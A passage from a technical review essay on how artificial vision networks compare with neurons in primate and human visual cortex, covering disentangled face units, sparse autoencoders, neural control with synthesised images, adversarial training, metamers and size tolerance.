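The best evidence for one-to-one matches comes from faces. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) used recordings of 159 neurons in AM, a face region of macaque IT, from monkeys viewing 2,100 photographs of faces. They trained a network called a β-VAE on the same photographs, without labels or neural data. The network compresses each picture into a short list of numbers, the activities of its latent units, and rebuilds the picture from them. A penalty of strength β pushes the latent units to vary independently of one another. One trained network had 11 informative units, and changing one at a time changed a fairly recognisable feature of the rebuilt face, such as its age, its hairstyle or whether it smiled.

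They then predicted each neuron from the latent units, using a regression that favours few non-zero weights, and measured how concentrated those weights were. If pⱼ is unit j's share of the weights for a neuron and D is the number of units, such an alignment score can take the form

alignment = 1 + Σⱼ pⱼ log_D pⱼ

With 11 units, the score is 1 if one unit has all the weight, 0.54 if three units share it equally, and 0 if all 11 do. The score measures how concentrated the weight is, so a neuron would still get a 1 if one unit predicted it poorly and the others didn't predict it at all. Readers therefore need the explained variance as well. Higgins and colleagues show that, for some neurons, a single unit accounts for most of what the model explains. One neuron's responses tracked the unit for gender, and another's tracked the unit for smiling.

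The most important control replaced the neurons with linear mixtures of them. This change would hardly affect ordinary regression scores, but the alignment scores fell almost to the level of random networks with equally sparse activity. The latent units therefore matched the neurons' own axes better than other axes in the same space. The random networks also scored well below the β-VAE on the real neurons, so sparseness alone cannot explain the match.

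Higgins and colleagues also aligned small subsets of the neurons with the full set to estimate how high the score could reasonably be. The subsets scored below 1 because several neurons often had similar preferences. The β-VAE scored about as well as the subsets. Across 400 networks trained with different values of β, those that separated the properties of faces more cleanly also aligned better with the neurons (correlation 0.96). The broad pattern held for 62 people whose faces the networks had not seen in training.

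None of this checks the labels, however, because a unit and a neuron could match closely even if "age" were the wrong name for both. When 300 people chose among 17 labels for each unit, they picked the most popular one only 32 per cent of the time on average, compared with 12 per cent by chance. Agreement ranged from 11 per cent for one unit to 70 per cent for another.

The result also depends on an unusual kind of network. The β-VAE aligned better than every alternative, including the deep convolutional classifier VGG and a hand-built model of faces that had previously explained these neurons best. Interpretability researchers more often study networks like VGG, and for those the experiment is closer to a negative result.

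Faces are also a favourable case because photographs of them share a layout and vary in a modest number of continuous ways, so a dozen units can describe much of the variation. β-VAEs have also learned separate properties of chairs and simple scenes, but the neural comparison covered only faces. In *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, Soulos and Isik (2024) extended the approach to human fMRI and found that such units predict the brain's responses well. That evidence is also limited to faces, and fMRI cannot show whether a unit matches a single neuron.

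### Category units that differ from category regions

A common approach for ordinary networks is to look for units selective for a category and compare them with the brain region selective for the same category. In *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) tested 35 networks using the method neuroscientists use to locate category-selective regions in people. They found category-selective units in every trained network, but no robust ones in untrained networks.

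Dipani and Ratan Murty then compared these units with nine category-selective regions in eight people, using 515 photographs. In a univariate comparison, which uses a region's overall response to each photograph, the median correlation was 0.71 between people and 0.56 between networks and people. In a multivariate comparison, which uses patterns of response, the values were 0.47 and 0.21. No network reached the level of agreement between people in either comparison. When they removed the category-selective units from the networks, the remaining units could still predict the regions' responses, and the selective units alone were not enough.

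The specific mismatches matter more for labeling units than the averages do. The fusiform face area, a human face region, responds about equally to human and animal faces, but the networks' face units did not. The parahippocampal place area responds less to scenes that contain people, but the networks' place units did not. The extrastriate body area is only weakly sensitive to clothing, unlike the networks' body units. A researcher who labeled the networks' units with the brain regions' descriptions would therefore mispredict how the units respond to animal faces, scenes with people, and clothing.

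These comparisons use fMRI, so some units might still match individual neurons inside the regions. But the comparisons do show that passing the same test doesn't make "selective for faces" a complete description of both systems.

A unit can also pass a test for selectivity without representing the property being tested. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, showed 500 photographs of 50 celebrities to a network trained to recognise faces, and found units in every layer whose activity differed between people. The units in early layers probably don't represent identity. Wang and colleagues suggest that contrast, wrinkles or colourful make-up can be enough to tell the celebrities apart at that stage.

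They also compared the units with single neurons in monkeys and people, and report that the two represent facial features in similar ways. In a separate test, they switched off all the units selective for a single person. This did about as much damage as switching off a random tenth of all units, and the network could still tell the faces apart. So the network may not need a particular unit, even if the unit has an accurate label and resembles a neuron in the brain.

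### Curves, and a feature that came from a network first

The features of early vision are simpler, so they are easier to compare one at a time. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described curve detectors in Inception v1, units that each respond to curves at a particular orientation, and traced through the weights how the network builds them from earlier detectors. Macaque V4 contains neurons that respond to smooth curves, so these units have a plausible biological counterpart. But neuroscientists knew of curve-selective neurons well before interpretability researchers studied these units, so anyone who expected networks to resemble the brain would have looked for curves and might have been too quick to see them.

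Olah and colleagues first described high-low frequency detectors in a vision model, Inception v1. They were not among the standard features that neuroscientists expected to find. These units respond when one side of their receptive field contains fine detail and the other side only gradual changes, as often happens where a sharply focused object stands in front of a blurred background. If networks and brains develop the same features, visual cortex should contain something similar.

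Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, fitted a model to recordings from mice, used it to create varied images predicted to excite a given neuron, and tested the predictions by showing the images to the mice. For some neurons, one part of the receptive field required a fixed pattern, while the other could contain a texture in any position. In natural images that excited these neurons, the border between the two parts tended to fall on object boundaries between fine and coarse detail.

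The resemblance is encouraging but partial, because the network feature's usual description does not include the fixed pattern in one half of the receptive field. Ding and colleagues also searched for whatever each neuron tolerated, rather than testing specifically for high-low frequency detectors. Their finding comes from mouse V1, so it does not establish that primates have such neurons.

A match predicted before recording is stronger evidence than one found afterwards because it is less likely to be a coincidence. Suppose an unrelated unit has a 1 per cent chance of looking like a convincing match for a certain neuron. If researchers choose one unit before recording, the chance of a false match is at most 1 per cent. If they search through 500 unrelated units after recording, the chance of finding at least one false match is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent.

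Checking the chosen match on new photographs removes most accidental matches, but not those that rest on a correlation also present in the new photographs, such as the one between face shape and skin texture. Testing a precise prediction can remove these too, because the prediction also specifies what the neuron should ignore. For example, researchers could predict that the neuron matching the smile unit of Higgins and colleagues will respond to a smile on a drawn face but not to a change of hairstyle.

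### What superposition hides and sparse autoencoders recover

Two systems can represent exactly the same features and still fail a one-to-one test. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, work out how superposition causes this. Suppose the features are independent and have equal variance, and each unit of one system carries a single feature while each unit of the other mixes *n* features equally. Each matched pair then has a correlation of only

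1/√n

If only one system mixes features, the correlation between matched units is 0.71 when each mixed unit combines two features, which is model B's soft-matching score, and 0.58 when it combines three. The score can fall further if both systems mix features. For example, if one system's units combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while the other's combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, matched units share only one of their two features and have a correlation of 0.5.

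Longon and colleagues tested whether networks arrange the same features differently by training pairs of miniature networks to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 units. The networks in each pair differed only in their random starting weights, but they mixed their shared features in different ways. Replacing the units with the entries of sparse autoencoders raised the soft-matching score substantially with 16 or 32 units. It lowered the score with 8 units, probably because those two networks had kept few features in common. Longon and colleagues used untrained autoencoders as a baseline, since a longer and sparser list of predictors might raise the score by itself.

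Similar increases appeared in the deep layers of full-sized image networks. Sparse autoencoders also improved linear predictions of human fMRI responses. Regression benefits as well as one-to-one matching because a sparse autoencoder sets weakly active entries to zero, which removes interference between features that a weighted sum of units in superposition cannot fully remove. Between networks, regression improved only when autoencoder entries were used to predict another network's ordinary units, because it is easier to predict a mixture of features from the separate features than the reverse.

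Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, compared brain activity with single dictionary entries instead of weighted sums. They trained an autoencoder for every layer of six vision networks. Then, for each small cube of tissue in the visual cortex of eight people, they found the entry whose activity across thousands of photographs most closely followed the tissue's. The best match had a similarity of 0.76, where 1 is perfect, but the average was only 0.24, or about 6 per cent of the variance.

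The average is low partly because single fMRI measurements are noisy. For a transformer trained to match images with captions, the best single entry had an average correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.28 for an encoding model with fitted weights. These correlations are too high to be explained by searching many entries, since with 9,000 photographs the best of 150,000 unrelated entries would typically reach only about 0.05. In the transformer's last layer, the entries that best matched regions selective for faces, bodies, scenes, words and food also responded to pictures of those things.

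This makes the face entry reasonable to test further, but it does not confirm the label, because an entry for skin texture or for portraits could also correlate with a face region's responses across everyday photographs.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders, among other methods, can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. They compare this risk to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in the brain scan of a dead salmon. Matches between dictionary entries and the brain therefore also need to be compared with those from an untrained copy of the network.

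Sparse autoencoders make the second premise easier to test because they give us directions to compare in layers whose units mix features. But the brain may use superposition too. Longon and colleagues prove that two systems with the same sparse features will match perfectly once an ideal method has recovered the features from both systems. In the brain, that would require recording from enough neurons to separate the features, and a few hundred sites may be far too few.

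### Are the units themselves good enough?

If a network's units already stand for single features, researchers can compare them with neurons directly. Evidence from 2026 makes single-feature units more plausible than they seemed a few years earlier. In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each unit's strong positive and strong negative activity as separate halves. He estimated that about 90 per cent of the halves have one main function, another 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Arora and colleagues found that around 200 units are enough to reproduce a language model's subject-verb agreement almost perfectly. Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates units and what the units contribute to a model's output, and found that this contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

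*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested written descriptions of units in a larger Qwen model. The descriptions predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a unit would activate in a given passage or in random text. Some units, however, responded to unrelated things. Switching off the weakest 92 per cent of activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent.

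How these results scale is still in dispute. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many units 23 language models need at each step to stay within the same 2.9 per cent limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 38 per cent in the smallest model to 22 per cent in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. A unit can be easy to describe even if the model needs very many, so this finding bears more on the effort of explaining a whole model than on the label of any one unit.

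Comparisons with neurons would be more meaningful if each unit in the network represented a single feature, mainly because a low one-to-one score would be easier to interpret. When units may mix several features through superposition, a low score could mean either that the network lacks the brain's features or that it stores them in a different arrangement. The second explanation is less likely if each unit represents one feature.

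Two systems whose units don't mix unrelated things can still sort the same things into broader or narrower categories. Cammarata retrained Inception v1 at sizes spanning a 300-fold range and found that smaller versions had coarser units, with one unit covering many kinds of car where a larger network had several units. Suppose one picture in ten shows a car, and cars come in ten equally common kinds. A unit for all cars and a neuron for just one kind would then have a correlation of only 0.3, although neither mixes unrelated things. Regression with positive weights could recover the relationship in one direction, predicting the car unit by adding up ten such neurons, one for each kind.

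The choice of layer and images also matters. In a transformer, Arora and colleagues got circuits about 100 times smaller when they used the units just after the activation function instead of the outputs these units feed into. Of the two, only the units have privileged axes. Mao and colleagues used the outputs of whole layers, where using a dictionary is easier to justify than comparing raw entries. Tigges and colleagues found that units have most of their influence when they are strongly active, roughly in the top or bottom 3 per cent of their range. But a correlation across all images also includes weak activity, which the label may not describe.

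Almost all of this evidence comes from language models, and it does not make IT neurons easier to label. Many respond to sets of objects with nothing obvious in common. *Complete or Sparse* tests more directly whether interpretable units are the ones that different systems share. In all twelve comparisons between pairs of vision networks, units with higher interpretability scores tended to have closer counterparts in the other network. Between the two monkeys in the Majaj recordings (58 and 110 IT sites), the corresponding correlations were only 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant.

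Cammarata's retrained Inception v1, whose late units are far more interpretable than the original's, would allow a cleaner experiment. Researchers could compare both versions with IT using linear regression and one-to-one matching. If the retrained version did better only in one-to-one matching, and lost that advantage after a rotation, its more interpretable units would also be closer to the brain's axes.

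## Testing models with images synthesised from them

Regression, one-to-one matching and rotation tests compare a network with the brain on images that experimenters chose in advance, mostly photographs. Researchers can also use an encoding model to design new images. They change a picture so that the predicted response of a neural site rises or falls, show it to the animal, and check whether the site responds as predicted.

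This test is harder to pass than one on photographs. Model D, the invented network with a unit for skin-like texture but nothing for the shape of a face, predicted a face-shape neuron's responses to photographs with a score of 0.9. An image designed to raise model D's prediction would gain skin-like texture but no face, so the neuron would not respond.

### From the prediction back to the pixels

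Let **x** be the list of pixel values in an image and f(**x**) the response that the encoding model predicts. The gradient ∇f(**x**) gives, for each pixel value, how fast the prediction would change if that value rose slightly. Software calculates it by working backwards from the prediction through every layer to the pixels. Training a network uses the same calculation to adjust the weights. Here researchers keep the weights fixed and adjust the image instead, over and over:

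**x** ← **x** + η∇f(**x**)

where η is a small step size. Subtracting the gradient instead of adding it lowers the prediction.

A typical input image has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, for a total of 150,528 numbers. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so most possible changes to these numbers hardly ever occur in the pictures used to fit the model. The gradient still assigns an effect to each change, and synthesis checks these untested predictions.

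The experiments usually take two days. On the first day, researchers record responses to photographs. Overnight, they fit the encoding model and synthesise the images. On the second day, they show these images to the same animal while recording from the same sites.

### Driving V4 beyond its natural range

In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used images synthesised from a model to control neurons in macaque V4. MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* describes two kinds of control, for which they modelled between 5 and 40 neurons at a time. In the first, which they called stretching, they tried to push one neuron's activity beyond its usual range. The synthesised images, which did not resemble any natural object, made the neurons about 40 per cent more active on average than natural images did. In the second, they tried to excite one neuron strongly while keeping its neighbours quiet.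 This worked for most of the neurons they tested, with little increase in the neighbours' activity.

The model's predictions were about 54 per cent accurate on the new images, compared with nearly 90 per cent on natural images. Some loss is to be expected, because a search for the image with the highest predicted response will find images for which the model overestimates the response, as well as images that really excite the neuron.

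Researchers have since used synthesis to describe what neurons respond to. *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4* used encoding models to create the most exciting image for each of many V4 neurons, then tested these images in the animals. The neurons responded selectively to features including textures, curves and repeating patterns.

An abstract from the Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* reports an fMRI test, in people, of images designed to activate particular brain regions. In 12 new participants, the images produced strong responses in the intended regions, and these were more category-selective than responses to natural images. But the method, BrainDiVE, uses a diffusion model, an image generator that has already learned what photographs look like. If the encoding model only steers the generator toward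 something face-like, and the generator produces a realistic face, the response is partly due to the generator.

### Different images, same activity

Synthesis can also reveal which differences between images a network is insensitive to. These insensitivities are called invariances, and a visual system needs them to recognise a car from any angle. If a network had the same invariances as people, two images that produced the same activity in one of its layers should look like the same kind of object to a person.

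Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tested this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced almost the same activity in a chosen layer as a particular photograph did. The result is a model metamer of the photograph. Later layers receive only that activity, so they match too, and the network gives both images the same label. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time.

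Metamers from early layers closely resembled the original photographs, but those from late layers often looked like noise, and people's accuracy at recognising them fell to near chance at the last stages. This happened in all ten standard networks, including the one that ranked first on a neural prediction benchmark at the time. People did no better with final-stage metamers from networks trained without labels, or from networks trained on stylised pictures to make them rely less on texture.

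This is a serious problem for feature labels. If the supposed face direction lies in a late layer that has noise-like metamers of portraits, it must be about as active for the noise as for the portraits, because the whole layer's activity is nearly the same for both. Its label is then wrong or at least incomplete, however well the layer predicts IT.

The experiment measured people's judgments, so it does not show how IT neurons would respond to the metamers, or whether each person has peculiar invariances. Nobody can synthesise metamers for a human brain, because that would require access to its connections and responses. Feather and colleagues argue that such invariances are not inevitable in a recognition system, since changes to a network's training or architecture can reduce them.

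Each network's invariances were largely specific to that network. Other networks usually failed to recognise metamers generated from a standard network's late stages, and the metamers they recognised best were also those people recognised best. Neural predictivity did not track these differences. Across 26 networks, correlations between metamer recognition and Brain-Score results for V4 and IT were modest and not significant after correction for multiple tests.

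Passing the test would prove little by itself. A network that copied its input would pass, because its only metamer of a photograph would be the photograph itself. Failing the test shows that a layer cannot fully account for human recognition, but some of the layer's features may still exist in the brain.

### Parametric control in face patches

In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to set a site's firing to a series of levels, rather than only evoke a strong response. They call this parametric control.

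They compared two versions of ResNet-50, one standard and one with adversarial training. An adversarial example is an image with a small change designed to make a network give the wrong answer. Adversarial training creates such changes throughout training and teaches the network to give the right answer anyway. It looks for network weights θ that minimise the average, over training images **x** with labels y, of

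max L(**x** + **δ**, y; θ), over all changes **δ** no larger than ε

where L measures the network's error. The result is often called a robust network, although larger or cleverer changes can still fool it.

The recordings came from electrode arrays in the IT face patches of two macaques. For each site, Prince and colleagues fitted one encoding model per network, using the responses to 800 photographs. The two networks predicted responses to other photographs about equally well, and at many sites their scores were almost identical. The control test used the five most reliable sites in each monkey.

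To create the images, they used feature accentuation, a technique from interpretability research. The technique starts from a real photograph, the seed, and changes it along the encoding model's gradient until the predicted response reaches a chosen level. They made a sweep of 11 images from each of ten seeds, with predicted responses ranging from below the seed's to above it. Each network therefore produced 110 images per site, which the monkey saw the next day.

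The control score is the correlation between the intended levels and the measured responses, averaged over the seeds. The table gives the mean for the five sites in each monkey, with the standard deviation across sites in brackets.

| | Robust ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.855 (0.055) | 0.470 (0.116) |
| Second monkey | 0.711 (0.123) | 0.308 (0.189) |

The robust network's images appeared to alter mainly the contours of faces, while the standard network's appeared to alter local textures such as hair and fur. The standard network thus behaved somewhat like model D, in that its texture features helped predict responses to photographs, but changing those textures had a much weaker effect on the neurons.

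The difference between the networks is large and appeared in both animals. But ten reliable sites in face patches are a small sample of IT, and other parts of IT might give different results. The score is also a correlation, so it does not measure the size of the effect. If an encoding model predicted that firing would double across a sweep, but firing rose steadily by only 10 per cent, the score would still be high.

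### Images on which models disagree

Researchers can create images for which two networks make opposite predictions, instead of testing each network on its own images. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) introduced this method. If two classifiers give an image different labels, at least one must be wrong, and the image is an adversarial example for that classifier. Researchers don't need to know the right label when they create the image, because they can ask people afterwards.

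In an interview for the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), Kriegeskorte gives the example of handwritten digits. People and models both classify ordinary digits almost perfectly, so researchers need other images to distinguish the models, such as an ambiguous shape that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to faces. They compared six networks that had the same architecture but had learned different tasks. They used pairs of faces for which the networks predicted different degrees of dissimilarity, and collected judgments from 864 people.

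Researchers can look for images that maximise the difference f₁(**x**) − f₂(**x**) between two encoding models' predictions for a neural site. Prince and colleagues did this with their robust and standard versions of ResNet-50. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses. Wang (2025) reports in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli* that images raised the neurons' activity when the robust network predicted strong firing and the standard one weak firing, and lowered it when the predictions were reversed.

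Wang concludes that the networks share the features that matter most for predicting responses to photographs. The features that only the robust network uses for its predictions match the brain better, while those that only the standard network uses are more often spurious. This comparison narrows down where the networks differ, but it can only identify the better of the two, and both might be wrong about images on which they agree.

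### More networks, and why good predictors can fail

The Harvard group then extended the experiment. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes recordings from V3 (an area next to V2), V4 and the front of IT in five macaques, and encoding models built on ten networks, including AlexNet, ResNets and vision transformers, some with adversarial training. All except AlexNet predicted responses to photographs about equally well, but they produced very different images. The adversarially trained ResNet and transformer consistently controlled firing as intended, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. Adversarial training therefore helps beyond face patches and convolutional networks. The Kempner Institute's announcement in October 2026 describes sweeps over 11 target firing rates, some far outside a neuron's normal range.

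Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for these results in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*. They note that networks that fail at control tend to produce changes in very fine detail, yet some of these networks can still predict which of another network's images will excite the neurons. They propose that prediction depends on how the fitted weights combine with the features of natural images, whereas synthesis follows the weights themselves, including those that natural images barely constrain.

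A small example makes this clearer. Suppose a neuron's response equals c, the strength of the contours in an image, and does not depend on t, the strength of its fine texture. Across photographs, c has a variance of 1 and t a variance of only 0.01, and the two vary independently. In ordinary regression, the typical error in a weight is proportional to one over the square root of the feature's variance. Noise in the recordings therefore causes ten times as much error in the weight for t as in the weight for c. Suppose the fitted model is

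f = c + 2t

The predictions of f for photographs have a correlation of 0.98 with the neuron's responses, because t hardly varies across photographs. But the quickest way to raise f is to increase t twice as fast as c. If c rises by 1 and t by 2, the prediction rises by 5 while the neuron's response rises by only 1. This increase in t is 20 standard deviations, far more than in any photograph. If a better model created the images by changing only c, f would predict the responses to them correctly.

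In this example, the layer contains exactly the feature that drives the neuron, and control fails because one weight was badly estimated. Poor control therefore does not prove that a network lacks the right feature. Refitting the mapping on some of the synthesised images would help to show whether it does, as with other unfamiliar images. The team that ran the V4 experiments planned to use their synthesised images in this way to make their model more accurate.

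### Small changes that steer IT

Synthesised images can look natural. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) subtly changed photographs, aiming to alter the activity of chosen IT sites without affecting the others. They used a robust ResNet-50 and fitted its mapping with 10,000 to 11,000 photographs per experiment, over ten times as many as Prince and colleagues used.

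They express the change in the responses of *n* sites as a list of numbers **Δ**, and the intended pattern of change as a direction **u** of length 1. The intended effect and the side effect are then

intended effect = **Δ** · **u**

side effect = ‖**Δ** − (**Δ** · **u**)**u**‖ / √(n − 1)

If the aim is to excite only the first of three sites and their responses change by 3, 0.5 and −0.5, the intended effect is 3 and the side effect is 0.5. These changes are measured in standard deviations of a site's responses to ordinary photographs, after adjusting for correlations between sites.

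Gaziv and colleagues give detailed results for three target sites in a group of seven. The average increases were 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations, each at least as large as the site's normal range. One site fired 54 to 294 spikes per second in response to the original photographs and an average of 514 in response to the changed ones. In four further experiments on three monkeys, they tried to produce specific patterns of change across ten sites. The intended effect averaged 2.7 standard deviations, about 2.6 times the unintended effect. In three of those experiments, eight of the ten target patterns were ones the model had rated easiest to achieve, so the average may be higher than it would be for randomly chosen patterns.

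The changes depended on the photograph, and the model predicted that no single pattern would have a net effect if added to every photograph. The model also overestimated how strong and how precise the real effects would be. Possible reasons are that each monkey's ventral stream differs from any single network, that the network is wrong, and that the mapping is inaccurate. When Gaziv and colleagues replaced the monkey with units taken from the network itself, the ratio of intended effect to side effect was only a fifth of what the fitted model predicted, even when they fitted the mapping with as many images as ImageNet contains. The network was exactly right in that simulation, so an imperfect fit was enough to reduce the precision.

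Most of the changes were barely visible, so IT sites can respond far more strongly than usual to a picture that looks almost the same to a person. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) had already questioned whether primate neurons are a model of robustness in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*. They designed adversarial changes directly against the activity of macaque neurons and concluded that robust networks may already resist such changes as well as the neurons do. People may still recognise the objects in these images because recognition depends on many neurons at once, or because later stages ignore the changes. Either way, strong activity at a single "face" site does not guarantee that a face is visible.

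### Does robust training make features more brain-like?

Besides the control experiments, the best evidence that robust training helps comes from metamers and from V1. In all of Feather and colleagues' comparisons of vision networks, people recognised metamers from the robust version significantly more easily than those from the standard one. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Robust networks also score higher on Muzellec and Kar's reverse predictivity.

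In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) compared 40 networks, 14 of them robust, with recordings from 166 neurons in macaque V1. The better a network classified adversarial examples, the better it predicted these neurons' responses (correlation 0.77). They also tested which spatial frequencies (how fine a pattern is) excited the networks' units most. Few V1 neurons respond best to very fine patterns, but many units in standard networks do. Robust networks had fewer such units, though still far more than V1. The standard ResNet-50 scored 0.76 for how closely its distribution of preferred frequencies matched V1's, and the robust version scored 0.82.

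Other results show little or no gain from robust training. It barely changes how well networks predict IT responses to photographs, and Qian and colleagues found that it did not bring networks closer to monkeys in how they separate categories such as faces and cars. Greater robustness does not reliably mean a closer match either. Among 25 robust networks, resistance to adversarial examples did not correlate significantly with how well people recognised the metamers.

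Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One had a first stage modelled on V1, and the other filtered out fine detail before each reduction in resolution to prevent false patterns. The second had much more recognisable metamers, especially at its intermediate stages, so something other than robustness must account for part of the improvement in recognisability.

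Adversarial training may make a network depend less on details to which primate neurons hardly respond, which would explain most of these findings. Such details vary little in photographs, so depending on them less would barely affect IT predictivity. It would affect synthesised images much more, because a badly estimated weight on fine texture can dominate them. Other networks also recognise the metamers of robust networks better, which supports this explanation. The training seems to have removed peculiarities of individual networks rather than added new invariances.

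However, smoother images explain only part of the benefit. When Feather and colleagues rewarded smoothness while synthesising metamers from a standard AlexNet, people recognised the metamers better than those made without the reward, but not as well as those from a robust AlexNet. The evidence therefore supports using robust networks to design images that control neurons. It also suggests that these networks contain fewer features foreign to the primate visual system, but does not show that the brain shares their remaining features.

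### What successful control supports

When a sweep of synthesised images changes a neural site's response as predicted, the result supports a feature claim about one direction in the network, the weighted sum that researchers fitted to the site. This weighted sum responds to the same image changes as the site does, at least near the seed images and over the range tested. The result supports the second premise of the argument from brain alignment better than a prediction score does, because a direction that merely correlates with the right feature in photographs would probably fail this test.

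However, the direction comes from the fit to the neuron. To test a face direction that an interpretability researcher had already labelled, researchers would have to synthesise a series of images along that direction and check whether a face site's responses track the changes. They would also have to test the label. The robust network's images appeared to emphasise face contours, but this is a judgment made by eye, and another property might have changed along with the contours. Prince and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with sparse autoencoders and with mappings that allow only a few positive weights, which would bring the test closer to individual features.

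Successful control cannot single out individual units in a model. Models A and B, which no image can distinguish, would produce identical synthesised images, even though only model A has a face unit. Successful control also does not show that the network's classifications depend on the fitted direction, because the network may never use that direction when it classifies images. In the animal, an image reaches the site through all the earlier stages and affects many other neurons on the way, so unlike electrical stimulation, it cannot isolate what the site contributes to behaviour.

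Prince and colleagues argue that their method also tests how a network computes a feature, because the gradient passes through every layer. An error in any layer could spoil the images, but the gradient combines the effects of all the layers into one number per pixel value, and different sequences of steps can give the same numbers. Suppose one network detects a face by adding evidence for the eyes to evidence for the nose, then adding evidence for the mouth, while another starts with the nose and mouth and adds the eyes last. Their intermediate units differ, but their final sums are equal for every image, and so are their gradients. No synthesised image could show which order the brain uses, if it uses either.

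Synthesis can distinguish two computations only if they produce different outputs for some image, such as a scrambled face. To learn the steps of a computation, researchers have to examine the intermediate stages of both the model and the visual system. Cowley (2023) points out that this is close to impossible for networks with tens of millions of parameters, and investigates whether far smaller models can predict neural responses accurately. If images synthesised from a small model could also control a neuron's response, researchers would have a sequence of steps short enough to check one at a time against earlier visual areas.

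## Whether matching responses mean matching computations

The third premise of the argument from brain alignment is that a network and the brain compute their shared features in the same way. It is open to doubt because different steps can compute the same function. Suppose *a* is the activity of a detector for small faces and *b* that of a detector for large faces, and a later neuron fires at the larger of the two values, so that it responds to faces of either size. If [x]₊ stands for x when x is positive and for zero otherwise, either of these circuits would do:

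circuit P: a + [b − a]₊

circuit Q: ½(a + b) + ½[a − b]₊ + ½[b − a]₊

Both circuits output 6 when *a* is 2 and *b* is 6, and their outputs match for all other values too. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish the circuits by recording from the final neuron. They might be able to by recording from the neurons in between, because only circuit Q contains one that fires when *a* exceeds *b*. But they would have to find that neuron among millions and establish that it feeds the final one, which electrodes can't show because they record only when neurons fire.

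An intervention would distinguish the circuits. If experimenters silenced the neurons that compute the bracketed terms, circuit P would output 2 and circuit Q would output 4.

P and Q are an extreme case because their outputs agree for every input. Most models that compute differently produce different outputs for at least some images, and experimenters who suspect a particular difference in computation can look for those images.

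### Tolerance to size

People who have seen an unfamiliar shape once can recognise it at a very different size. *Beyond neural predictivity*, by Rodríguez, Yu and colleagues, tests whether networks that predict IT well share this ability. An ordinary convolutional network has no built-in mechanism for handling size and has to learn size tolerance from examples. HMAX, the hand-designed model from 1999, has such a mechanism, so Rodríguez and colleagues gave it learned filters and trained it on ImageNet until it was about as accurate as widely used convolutional networks.

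Their version of HMAX processes several copies of each image, each about 19 per cent larger than the last. At two stages it combines the responses from neighbouring sizes, and near the end it combines all of them, so tolerance builds up gradually. The original model simply kept the largest response. At the intermediate stages, the new one takes a weighted average of the responses Fₛ at each size s:

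pooled response = Σₛ πₛFₛ, where πₛ = exp(qₛ) / Σₜ exp(qₜ)

Here qₛ is a score that the network learns to compute from the responses. If two neighbouring sizes have scores of 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the result is close to the response at the size with the higher score.

In the usual test on the Majaj recordings, HMAX and the convolutional networks predicted IT about equally well. Rodríguez and colleagues then fitted the mapping only on images of objects at a reference size and tested it on objects at roughly 0.75 to 1.35 times that size. HMAX's predictions stayed about as accurate, while those of the convolutional networks became substantially worse.

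Two further tests gave the same ranking. One used 27 pairs of similar-looking Korean characters. Given one example of a character, HMAX recognised it at other sizes as well as people did, and the standard networks did much worse. The other test concerned V4, where neurons prefer contours of a particular curvature relative to the size of the whole shape. For each responsive unit, Rodríguez and colleagues measured how steeply its response changed with the size of the shape, and they compared the distribution of these slopes with published data from V4:

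| Model | Median slope (0 = no effect of size) | Difference from V4 |
|---|---|---|
| HMAX | 0.08 | not significant (p = 0.21) |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | 0.16 | significant (p < 0.001) |
| AlexNet | 0.61 | significant (p < 0.001) |
| ResNet-18 | 0.75 | significant (p < 0.001) |

The transformer's units hardly depended on size and still did not match V4, so tolerance alone is not enough to pass this test.

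These results show that networks with similar predictivity can differ in how they handle size. They are weaker evidence that HMAX's pooling causes the difference, because its training differed too. HMAX's training included an extra penalty for responding differently to the same image at neighbouring sizes, over a fourfold range of sizes. The comparison networks were pretrained on randomly resized images without this penalty. Training a ResNet-18 with the same penalty would show how much the pooling contributes. All the results also come from a single training run of HMAX.

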